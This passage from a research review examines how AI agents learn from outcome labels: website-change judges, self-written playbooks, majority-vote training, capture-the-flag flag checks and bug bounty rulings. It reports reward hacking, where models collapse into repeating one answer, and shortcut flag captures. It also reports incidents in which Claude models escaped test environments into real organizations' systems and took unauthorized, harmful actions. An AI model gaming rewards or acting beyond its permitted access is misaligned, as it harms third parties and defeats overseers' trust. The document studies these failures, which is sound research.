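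Park and Choi also changed their definition of false progress. Their registered plan counted an accepted change as false progress only if sign-ups stayed exactly level. By that definition, all three gates had a false-progress rate of zero on the main task, because every unhelpful change they accepted had reduced sign-ups. The published analysis counts losses too, which makes better sense, and Park and Choi report both versions. They had not completed the step that would have frozen the plan before the experiment.

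The simulated customers are a more serious limitation. Park and Choi wrote the formula for what these customers liked, and a judge's knowledge of real customers may not help much to predict it. They reply that real customers are hard to predict too. By some reports, about two-thirds of the website changes that experts considered plausible fail to improve the intended measure in large online experiments. That supports the direction of the result but not the size of the gaps between gates. Real sign-ups are also noisy and slow to arrive, so a gate that accepts only visible gains would reject some good changes by chance.

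The judge in this experiment saw its past verdicts but never their results, so it could not learn that heavier pages did badly with these customers. The experiment therefore does not show how well a judge would do after learning from some outside results.

The agent's underlying model also stayed the same throughout. Park and Choi varied which edits to a website were kept, whereas developers often want the agent itself to learn from its successes.

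### Notes and instructions written without true labels

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested a system in which a model learns by writing a playbook, a growing list of strategies, warnings and pieces of code that it reads before each task. The model attempts a task, reviews the attempt for lessons, and adds them to the playbook as separate entries. DeepSeek-V3.1 did all three steps. The researchers built some playbooks with the correct answers available during the review and others without them.

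The tests used AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, and two sets of financial questions, Formula and FiNER. Formula requires calculations using financial concepts. In FiNER, the model tags items in company filings with one of 139 categories. The table gives average percentage scores on new tasks after the system built its playbook from a training set.

| Task | No playbook | Playbook built without labels | Playbook built with labels |
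|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The playbook built without labels achieved about 86% of the gain achieved with true labels on AppWorld and Formula, but only about 5% on FiNER. When the system instead updated its playbook after each test question, learning without labels lowered the FiNER score to 67.3, below the score with no playbook, while learning with labels raised it to 76.7. The Formula score again improved without labels, reaching 78.5, slightly above the 76.5 it reached with them.

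Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains on AppWorld to feedback from running code. If an agent calls an app incorrectly, it gets an error message, and the right way to make the call is worth writing down. The agent can learn from these messages how to operate the apps, but not that it paid the wrong person. The difference between the two financial tests probably has a similar cause. A model can catch a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but it can't tell from a filing which of two similar tags the answer key uses. If it guesses wrong, it may record the guess as a rule and apply it to later items.

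Dynamic Cheatsheet, an older system of the same general kind, also learned during the test. Without labels, it scored 68.3 on FiNER and 62.5 on Formula, below the unaided model on both financial tests. It did slightly better than the playbook system on FiNER but far worse on Formula, so the design of the memory matters as well as the labels. In further tests by Zhang and colleagues, the playbook system stayed above the unaided model even with some harmful lessons in the playbook, and fell below it only when every update was harmful.

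ReasoningBank, whose judge marks attempts without reference answers, also improved results consistently. On WebArena's website tasks, Ouyang and colleagues report gains with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 46.7% to 53.9%) and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (from 41.7% to 46.3%). On SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, memory raised the share of bugs fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

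The agent also learned from attempts that the judge marked as failures. On the shopping part of WebArena, it succeeded on 39.0% of tasks without memory, 46.5% with notes from apparent successes only, and 49.7% with notes from apparent failures as well. Having the agent make five attempts at each task and compare them before writing its notes raised the success rate of a single attempt to 53.0%. Comparing attempts makes it easy to spot a step that works in one and fails in another, which a single attempt can't show. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) still uses self-judged memory, running ReasoningBank with the tested model judging its own attempts from the request and the visible record, without the benchmark's hidden scores.

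A model may fail to use even correct labels. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models retried questions up to ten times. After each wrong answer, another model that knew the solution explained the mistake without giving the answer away. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy each model would reach if it acted on all the good feedback, and every model levelled off below that estimate. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models remained 15 to 25% short. The explanations still helped a good deal. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of these problems with them, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

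Park and Choi found that a bare accept or reject did nearly as well as full numbers. Their gate restored the better version of the site after a rejection, so it could help even if the agent learned nothing from the rejection. The models in the feedback study had to work out a better answer themselves, which may explain the apparent inconsistency.

### Training on a model's agreement with itself

Majority voting is a popular substitute for true labels in reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that gave this answer gets a reward of 1. The experiments so far mostly use math questions with short final answers rather than agents that act over many steps, but they directly test how much a model can improve using its own verdicts.

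In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. At its best, voting roughly doubled the model's original accuracy with each collection. With two of them, this peak matched the result of training on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, voting reached 75% of the final performance of training on the correct answers.

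The model then collapsed on DAPO. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Because its answers always matched each other, it earned the highest possible reward. The same collapse happened on an easier dataset when training continued long enough.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes similar collapses with three kinds of self-generated reward. In one example the model reasoned correctly to the end and then entered "0" as its answer, because that was the answer most likely to match its other attempts. Checking answers against those for a rephrased version of the question kept training stable. Shafayat and colleagues found three other remedies:

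- *Stopping early.* Correct answers for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
- *Freezing the labels.* If the original model casts all the votes before training begins, the trained model can't change the labels by changing its answers. Training was stable and reached about the same accuracy.
- *Using easier problems.* Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse and brought results close to those from correct answers on the full set. Choosing the problems on which the model already agreed with itself worked too, and this needs no correct answers.

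A model can also train on the test questions themselves without seeing the answers. Shafayat and colleagues saw modest gains from this and no collapse, perhaps because one such test had 30 problems and the model soon had nothing more to gain from agreeing with its own majority answers. An earlier method called TTRL, which Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) discuss in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, produced a larger gain. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, a typical single answer was more accurate than the original majority vote.

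### Why training on wrong votes can help

That last result is hard to explain by looking at each question separately. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote rewards push a model toward whichever answer it already finds most likely, right or wrong. By that reasoning, voting can make a model more consistent, but it can't correct the model's answer to a question it usually gets wrong.

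Wilson and colleagues argue that this overlooks how training combines the lessons from a large batch of questions into one change to the model. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. They looked at 76 questions that the majority got wrong in one batch, and estimated that the combined change still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

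Mathematically, they split the change that voting produces into two parts:

*G*(vote) = (1 − *β*) *G*(true) + *E*.

*G*(true) is the change that correct labels would produce, *β* is the fraction of it that voting loses, and *E* is whatever points in an unrelated direction. Losing a fraction of *G*(true) only slows learning, so the danger is *E*, whose size depends on how errors combine across the *B* questions in a batch. The useful changes from different questions share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to *B*. Errors specific to each question partly cancel because their directions vary, so their sum grows only with the square root of *B*, and the useful part dominates in a large batch. If the errors also share a direction, their sum grows in proportion to *B* too, and a larger batch does not reduce them relative to the useful part.

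If a checker flips each reward at random with probability *ε*, the expected change is (1 − 2*ε*) *G*(true). The checker accepts correct answers at rate 1 − *ε* and wrong ones at rate *ε*, so its *J* is also 1 − 2*ε*. This agrees with the earlier result that random errors only slow training.

Wilson and colleagues tested the role of shared errors by corrupting correct labels in two ways and comparing each resulting direction with the one from clean labels. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. Flipping 20% of the labels at random gave a score of 1, within the margin of error. Flipping 20% by a common rule, which penalized the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, gave 0.29. Flipping 31% by the same rule gave −0.13, so training would have started to move the model slightly away from the truth. Majority voting scored 1, within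 the margin of error, on all five models, so its mistakes behaved like random ones.

Over a full training run, correct answers still worked better than majority votes as training labels. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each type of label and had it answer 500 new problems 64 times each. The majority answer was right on 74.7% of the problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on correct answers. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at about 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with correct answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give on its first try the answer it would previously have reached by majority vote. But of 66 difficult problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training on votes, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

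These runs lasted 20 steps of 256 questions each, or about 5,000 questions. The collapse on DAPO came after at least 6,400 questions, so the two studies are compatible. A model that answers "0" to everything has replaced its scattered mistakes with one shared mistake, which does not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues did not study a collapse, but they found that errors from successive steps were already accumulating slightly faster than purely random errors would.

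### Models that fail on their own votes

Most of the successes come from Qwen models, which have had extensive training in mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

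Wilson and colleagues found that rewarding a model for confidence in its own words, without any vote, led to collapse in every setting they tried. Confidence can be informative at the start. They cite earlier studies in which rewarding it recovered much of the gain from true labels. In their own tests, one such reward, adjusted for length, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on Qwen models before training, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. Because confidence favours the same style of response on every question, its errors are shared across questions from the start.

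The direction of the first training step poorly predicts how training will end. Wilson and colleagues found that votes and true labels agreed before training for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, among other models, yet it did not improve when Rahman and colleagues trained it on votes. Rahman and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that does not support the model's answers. Such a model can learn to produce the rewarded answer without learning a method that works on other problems.

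They then trained the basic version of the same Llama model on 52 billion words and word fragments of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. After that, majority voting did improve the model. Training on the solutions without the reasoning was not enough for voting to help. Voting thus helped after the model had learned sound methods from outside material, produced by people or other models.

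### When the work itself contains the evidence

Internal judgement worked well in these experiments when the work itself contained evidence of whether it had succeeded. Park and Choi's judge was reliable when it could compare the site with a list of requirements, and the playbooks improved without labels where code returned errors or a calculation could be repeated. Park and Choi cite a similar result from EvilGenie, a coding benchmark, where a model judge was very good at spotting programs that cheated their tests and hidden tests added little. Anyone reading the code can see when a program was written to recognize particular test cases.

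The evaluator must also look at the evidence and be able to interpret it. The self-verdict gate did no better when it had access to the requirements, because it never checked them. Advani's judges of customer-service conversations did poorly even when they had the list of expected actions.

Majority voting works under a looser condition. Nobody checks the answers, so the method relies on the model's tendency to give the right answer more often than any single wrong one. That tendency is strong in a model that already knows the subject, but training can destroy it, and the loss doesn't show in the votes because agreement keeps rising.

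Neither kind of evidence was available for the sign-up page. The effect of a testimonial depended on the customers, so neither a more careful reading of the page nor agreement among a hundred readings would have revealed it.

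## Captured flags in security exercises

Security trainers had an answer to the labelling problem long before AI agents existed. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, organizers build a system with a deliberate weakness and plant a secret string, the *flag*, where a player should be able to read it only by exploiting that weakness. The player gets a description of the challenge and either files or access to a running service. A program accepts a submitted string only if it exactly matches the flag. AI researchers now reuse challenges from past competitions to test and train agents.

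Checking a submitted flag produces a label within seconds, costs almost nothing and covers every attempt. An agent on tau2-bench could tell a customer about a nonexistent refund, but an agent in a security exercise gets no credit for claiming to have found the flag unless it submits the string itself. The checker reads only that string, so persuasive writing has no effect, and flags are normally too long to guess.

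*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of flag. Some challenges have a fixed flag, and the checker stores only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Others generate the flag when the challenge starts. If the developer changes it for every attempt, a copied or memorized flag is useless. Fixed flags are occasionally wrong because people recorded them by hand, and the researchers found four bugs in the archive they used.

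In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) call security "uniquely suited" to agents that improve through repeated attempts. It is usually obvious when an attack has worked, finding flaws pays well enough to justify a lot of computing, and an attacker can often practise on a copy that resets to the same starting state. The last condition doesn't hold for live systems that react to earlier attempts, for example by locking an account. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that most security agents work on the stages of security work that give immediate, verifiable feedback.

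### When almost every attempt fails

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that when agents are scored by captured flags, one that completes every step except the last gets the same zero as one that hardly tried.

This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning that compares attempts within a group. If an agent solves a task 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, and the model learns nothing from such a group. The table shows how quickly this waste changes with the success rate.

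| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 that all fail | Groups with both successes and failures | Attempts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 85% | 15% | about 108 |
| 5% | 44% | 56% | about 29 |
| 10% | 19% | 81% | about 20 |
| 50% | almost none | almost all | 16 |

Even the mixed groups provide a poor training signal when success is rare. At a 1% success rate, 93% of them contain exactly one success. That attempt gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with −0.26 for each failure, and training reinforces everything the agent did in it, including the useless steps. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, in which the updates are noisy because they depend on so few successes. The problem also occurs outside security. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026),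 a one-billion-parameter Llama model received no reward on 83% of its attempts at basic programming problems.

One remedy is to start with easier tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the learning signal is strongest on tasks that the model solves about half the time. Another remedy, used in *State2State* (2026), is to discard groups of attempts with identical outcomes and sample again. This makes each update more useful, but the discarded attempts still use compute, and at a 1% success rate there are about 92 of them for every usable group.

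Developers can also divide a task into subtasks and give credit for each. AutoPenBench, which He and colleagues cite, is a set of 33 simulated break-ins that awards partial credit for milestones. A model judge decides which milestones the agent has reached, so this credit is less independent than a captured flag. Automatic checks for each milestone would avoid this problem, but someone has to write them for every task.

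In a simpler method that needs no comparisons, the developer collects many attempts, keeps only those that captured the flag, and trains a model to imitate them. A single success provides a training example, but tasks the agent never solves still contribute nothing.

After capture-the-flag competitions, players often publish write-ups of how they solved a challenge, and these can be used to train agents. A project described by He and colleagues turned 6,188 write-ups into training examples. One model acted as the competitor and another simulated the computer's responses, so no real system had to run. Training on these examples raised the scores of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by 13.1 percentage points across three benchmarks. But write-ups mostly record what worked, so a model trained on them gets few examples of failed attempts, which might help it learn to recover from mistakes.

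### Agents improved with flags

CTF-Dojo combines write-ups with real flag checks. Zhuo and colleagues had two models attempt 658 challenges from 50 competitions, with up to 40 turns per attempt. They found published write-ups for 150 of the challenges, removed any flags, and gave the text to the models as hints. The hints raised the models' success rate by up to 64% in relative terms. The models' 1,006 successful runs covered 274 challenges. The researchers removed the hints from the records and kept at most two runs per challenge so that easy tasks would not dominate. This left 486 examples.

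Zhuo and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on these examples. The trained models outperformed the baseline models by up to 9.9 percentage points on three benchmarks of unseen challenges, and the largest solved 31.9% of the challenges on its first attempt. This is a sizeable gain from so few examples, but it came partly from the hints, which helped create the successes that the flag check selected.

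Wei and colleagues ran a Qwen coding model on challenges from a high-school competition, without using hints or stronger models. In a single pass over 54 practice challenges, the model produced 33 successful runs, and training on those alone improved its results on 36 new challenges. Training for twice as long made its attempts less varied, so it gained less from having several tries.

The headline result is larger, but it counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. On average, the original agent solved 58% of the new challenges in a single attempt. The best method had the model rewrite its instructions after each failure and try again. With less than $36 of computing, it raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Much of the gain therefore came from having a reliable check that could pick one success out of many tries. An attacker has the same advantage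 with a resettable copy of the target, but not with a single try at a live system.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by also giving the unchanged agent 16 attempts per target. The system revises an agent's instructions, its notes on tools and techniques, and how it filters output, but not the underlying model. After each failure, a model diagnoses what went wrong and writes several revised agents, which try again. The table gives averages across four models. CVE-Bench uses flaws from real web applications, and agents attempt it with or without a description of the flaw.

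| Benchmark | One attempt, unchanged agent | 16 attempts, unchanged agent | Up to 16 attempts, revised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 19% | 26% | 38% |
| AutoPenBench | 32% | 45% | 66% |
| CVE-Bench, no description | 15% | 17% | 31% |
| CVE-Bench, with description | 19% | 31% | 38% |

Across all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, revision beat repetition by an average of 13.6 points. Every variant has the same outcome label until an agent succeeds, so a model scores each failed attempt from 0 to 100 for progress, and the system builds on the highest-scoring variants. This completion proxy guides the search, and the executable flag check only determines when it ends. Because the system starts afresh on each target, the gains show better search on individual problems, not a general improvement in the agent's security skills.

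### Past vulnerabilities as answer keys

Past flaws in real software, which contains no planted flags, can serve a similar purpose. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoHunt, a system built from public advisories, which are notices about known flaws in released software. An agent audits an old version of a program without seeing the advisory. An evaluator compares the agent's findings with the known flaw and looks for evidence from running the program. Another agent then edits the audit procedure, a text that starts empty, to address the failures. The system keeps the edit only if the edited procedure scores better on the same batch of cases.

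The researchers used 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025 to develop the procedure and 371 from the first four months of 2026 to test it. The later dates make it unlikely that the models had memorized the answers. An agent running GPT-5.4 produced working demonstrations of 4 of the 371 flaws (1.1%) without the procedure and 23 (6.2%) with it. An agent running the open model GLM-5.1 demonstrated 31 with its own procedure, compared with 13 for OpenAI's commercial Codex Security product.

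The procedure also helped other models. When a smaller Qwen model used the procedure that GLM-5.1 had developed, the share of known flaws it found rose from 2.4% to 6.5%. This suggests that the system had recorded some general method, since the flaws in the test programs were new to it. The absolute rates remain low, but they may understate the agents' work because an auditor gets no credit for finding a real flaw that is missing from the answer key. EvoHunt has also led to 28 confirmed disclosures in 18 open-source projects, so some of its findings have passed outside review.

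BountyBench, which a team led from Stanford University released in 2025, does something similar with bug bounties, the rewards that organizations pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. It covers 40 past bounties, worth $10 to $30,485, in 25 real systems. The researchers rebuilt each system with its flaw, servers and data, and stored a working demonstration of the flaw and a patch that removes it.

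Rebuilding the system from an old bug bounty report turns the bounty programme's ruling into a check that anyone can repeat. An agent looking for a flaw must write a program that demonstrates it. The program passes if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one, which ties its success to that flaw. An agent asked to repair the system passes if the stored demonstration stops working and the system's normal functions still run. The result is available as soon as the program has run, whereas the bounty programme may have taken weeks to rule on the original report.

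### How the agent got the string

A correct flag shows that the agent obtained the string, but exercises are meant to test whether it could exploit a weakness. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 challenges. Two model judges searched the record of each attempt for the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed a demonstrated attack.

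Agents captured flags without a demonstrated attack in several ways, not all of which were cheating. Some agents found a flag that the challenge had left exposed, and some looked one up. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. Human reviewers examined all of these cases and concluded that the agent had worked out 115 of the flags, recalled nine from training and guessed one. Working out a coded message without running a program is a legitimate solution, so the share of flags without a demonstrated attack overstates the share that agents obtained by shortcuts. Security researchers also checked a sample of 92 attempts and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of genuine exploitation and 86.7% of the verdicts of no demonstrated attack.

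Requiring evidence of an attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed how the models ranked. The correlation between the rankings with and without this requirement was 0.60 overall and close to zero on one benchmark. A keyword search on the command that first revealed the flag was a poor substitute for reading the whole record. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the supported ones as suspect (Youden's *J* of about 0.01), because the same command can be part of a careful analysis in one attempt and a lucky find in another.

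Milner and colleagues object that projects such as CTF-Dojo train on successful runs without examining how the agent got the flag. If an agent found an exposed flag by searching the files, training reinforces the search. Searching for flags may raise the agent's score on other badly built challenges, but it doesn't help on a real system, which has no flag to find.

Published solutions create a similar problem. Milner and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a reused benchmark and 6.3% of those in live competitions. Published solutions may explain part of this gap, since web search raised one agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1% and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. The live challenges may also have been harder. Changing the flag for every attempt stops an agent from submitting a published flag, but the agent can still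 follow a published method.

### When there is no flag to find

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during capture-the-flag tests. A fuller assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth incident, from January.

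In all four tests, success meant retrieving a flag from a fictional target. In one, the flag was the name of a user of a chat application. The instructions said the model had no internet access and put no limits on where it could look, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The models attacked outside systems, and Anthropic reports no captured flag in any of the incidents. A developer reading only the flag results would have seen ordinary failures, because a flag check doesn't record what else an agent did.

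In two of the incidents, the model could no longer reach its intended target. In the first, the target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. In the other, the model accidentally cut off its own access and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the first case and allowed the model to give up without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

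The missing exit does not fully explain the incidents. In July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorized actions.

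These were tests, not training runs, so they don't show that rewarding flags caused the behaviour, and Anthropic found no single cause. In the usual exercises, every task has a solution, so giving up is never correct. Anthropic responded by making some newer training tasks impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts this without trying to get around the obstacle. A version of Mythos 5 trained with a wider range of such tasks and others that teach boundaries averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

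Anthropic also added a simulated exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates don't predict how the models behave in ordinary use. The two newer models took these actions only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

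Outside exercises, an agent can't assume that a weakness exists. He and colleagues note that a typical challenge names the target, guarantees a weakness and has no active defences. They cite a test on 15 real vulnerabilities in which GPT-4 succeeded 87% of the time with a description of the flaw and 7% without one. The model is old, but the gap shows how much an exercise may help an agent by pointing to the flaw.

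The labels also differ between exercises and real audits. An agent that returns nothing from an exercise has failed, but returning nothing from a real audit may be correct. If the agent reports a flaw in a real audit, someone has to judge the report because no planted string can confirm it. The company XBOW faced this when it moved its security agent from exercises to live bug bounty programmes.

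## Triage decisions on bug bounty platforms

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other organizations. In a bounty programme, the client lists the systems that outsiders may test and pays for valid reports of security flaws. Some clients instead run vulnerability disclosure programmes, which invite reports without promising payment. XBOW entered its agent on HackerOne as an outside researcher, and by June 2025 the agent led the platform's US ranking.

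A client's ruling on a bug report is a useful outcome signal because the client didn't build the agent, knows its own systems, and often has to pay for the reports it accepts, which gives it little reason to be lenient. But the client decides whether the report calls for action, which isn't quite the same as whether the agent found a real flaw.

### From submission to ruling

More than 85% of HackerOne's programmes use its triage service, according to HackerOne's *Beyond the Noise*. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes the path of a report under this service:

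1. An AI agent reads the report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. It can forward the report to the validation team, leave it to a human intake analyst, ask the researcher for more information or, if it is confident enough, close the report itself.
2. HackerOne's analysts check the reports that remain. They close the invalid ones and send the rest to the client with steps to reproduce the flaw, a suggested severity and a suggested payment.
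3. The client's security team makes the final decision. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a handbook page for one client's staff, tells them to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation before they accept a report.

The resulting label is the report's *state*. The table combines the definitions in HackerOne's *Report States* with the points in HackerOne's *Reputation*.

| State | Meaning | Change in reputation |
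|---|---|---|
| Triaged | A reviewer has confirmed the flaw, and the client still has to fix it | +7, provisional |
| Resolved | The client has fixed the flaw | keeps the +7 |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the client already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5 |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw and no effect on security | −5 |
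| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is abusive or incomprehensible | −10 |

A duplicate report scores +2 if the original wasn't yet public and the client went on to resolve it, and −5 if the original was already public or not applicable. Bounties add 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with the programme's average. HackerOne limits how many reports a researcher can submit when their reputation falls.

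These points look like a reward scale for reinforcement learning, though neither XBOW nor HackerOne describes training an agent on them directly. Suppose an agent gives a finding a probability *p* of acceptance and expects "not applicable" otherwise. Ignoring bounties, its expected score for submitting is 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive if *p* is above about 42%. If the likely alternative is "informative", which deducts no points, the expected score is positive at any chance of acceptance. A researcher can also withdraw a report before triage without losing points. An agent trained on this scale could therefore learn to submit doubtful findings and withdraw those that a reviewer began to question.

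HackerOne also publishes each researcher's average points per report, called Signal, which doesn't reward volume alone. Signal wouldn't discourage researchers from withdrawing reports, though, because it excludes duplicates and reports that researchers closed themselves, according to HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*.

### XBOW's success rate under three labelling rules

XBOW's own account from June 2025, *The Road to Top 1*, gives the results of nearly 1,060 submissions. Clients had resolved 130 and triaged 303. Another 33 were new and 125 were awaiting the client's review. The closed reports included 208 duplicates, 209 informative reports and 36 that were not applicable. These counts total 1,044, so the breakdown omits about 16 submissions.

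| What counts as a success | Reports | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Resolved or triaged | 433 | 41% |
| Resolved, triaged or duplicate | 641 | 60% |

The agent's work is identical in all three rows. Part of the difference arises because 158 reports had no ruling yet, and leaving them out would raise the middle figure to 48%. Most of the difference comes from how a developer interprets each state.

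Resolved and triaged reports both describe findings that a reviewer accepted as real flaws, but the client has fixed only the resolved ones. XBOW writes that most of the 303 triaged reports went to disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw but didn't fix it. A developer who counts only resolved reports is therefore partly measuring whether clients fix flaws.

A *duplicate* verdict usually means that the agent found something real but wasn't first. A company that depends on bounties would count this as a failure, because normally only the first report earns money. But XBOW sells security tests, and customers for those want to hear about every flaw, including the easy ones, so a duplicate is a success for that kind of company. Training an agent to avoid duplicates would steer it away from flaws that other people find quickly, and attackers may find those quickly too. The 60% is somewhat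 high, however, because a report can also be a duplicate of an invalid one.

According to XBOW, many of its 209 reports marked "informative" went to programmes that exclude flaws in third-party software or whole classes of attack, such as cache poisoning, in which an attacker gets a server to store and serve a harmful page. The same finding can therefore be valid for one programme and informative for another. A model trained on the labels alone would be rewarded for a finding in one case and not in the other, with nothing in its input to explain the difference, so each task needs to include the programme's rules. More specific labels would also help. *Submission states & close reasons*, from the rival platform Intigriti, lists a separate "out of scope" reason, whereas HackerOne often uses "informative" for such reports.

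The *not applicable* state comes closest to a direct judgment that the agent was wrong. But XBOW's own team closed most of the 36 reports in this group, so many of these labels record the developer's judgment rather than the clients'.

XBOW's post also asserts that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", which its own count of 245 informative and inapplicable reports contradicts.

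Clients rated the severity of 885 of the agent's reports over 90 days: 6% critical, 27% high, 59% medium and 7% low. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins compared the agent to researchers who make a living from many small bugs. Its score of around 17 out of 50 reflected lower- to medium-severity findings. Prins said such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, denied that the agent found only simple flaws. A leaderboard that adds up points can't show which of them is right, because many modest findings can outscore a few serious ones.

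### What reached the clients

The clients never saw the agent's raw output, because XBOW puts each finding through *validators*, automated checks that try to confirm it. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser, a validator opens the page in a real browser and checks that the code ran. Some validators are programs like this one, and others use a language model. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on the agent, prefers the programs. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he says he has "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" when they report a vulnerability. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

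XBOW's security staff then reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools requires. The company also chose the agent's targets. It used language models and manual work to read the programmes' rules, scored candidates by signs such as login forms and visible defences, and grouped near-identical sites so that the agent didn't test the same page repeatedly. One programme removed XBOW because its rules forbade automatic scanners.

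The rulings therefore measure the agent, the validators, the staff and the choice of targets together. The acceptance rate could rise because the agent improved or because the validators and staff became stricter. The developer could separate the two by keeping the findings that the validators and staff rejected, but those never receive an outside label. Flaws the agent missed also go unlabeled, because when it reports nothing on a site, no client rules on whether it overlooked something. The rulings thus contain information about false alarms but almost none about misses.

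Still, the rulings reflect what the client considers worth fixing, which the validators can't determine by, for example, confirming in a browser that a script ran. The agent submitted only findings that had passed validation and human review, yet about a fifth of them were ruled informative.

### Accounts of agents that improved

XBOW describes its place on the leaderboard as a benchmark and a way to "collect traces to reinforce our models". A trace is the record of an agent's steps, so this suggests XBOW uses the bounty work in training, though the post doesn't explain how. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, adds that the company released each new capability on the platform, where an "immediate and unfiltered" feedback loop forced it to improve accuracy and reduce false positives. Around 45% of the findings still awaited resolution in June, so not all the rulings were immediate, and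 the validators were presumably the faster part of the loop.

In *Why Real-World Testing Makes Agentic Pentesting Smarter Over Time*, Willis gives HackerOne's account of how it improves the agent it sells for testing clients' systems. Before launch, HackerOne ran its agents on more than 100 real web applications. Human researchers reviewed the findings, and engineers used the results to change the product, sometimes within hours. Willis reports that this work extended coverage of three classes of flaw and reduced crashes on unfamiliar applications by about 20%. Willis also reports 88% "fix-verified accuracy", more than double what the model achieved alone, but that figure comes from benchmark tests, not the live systems.

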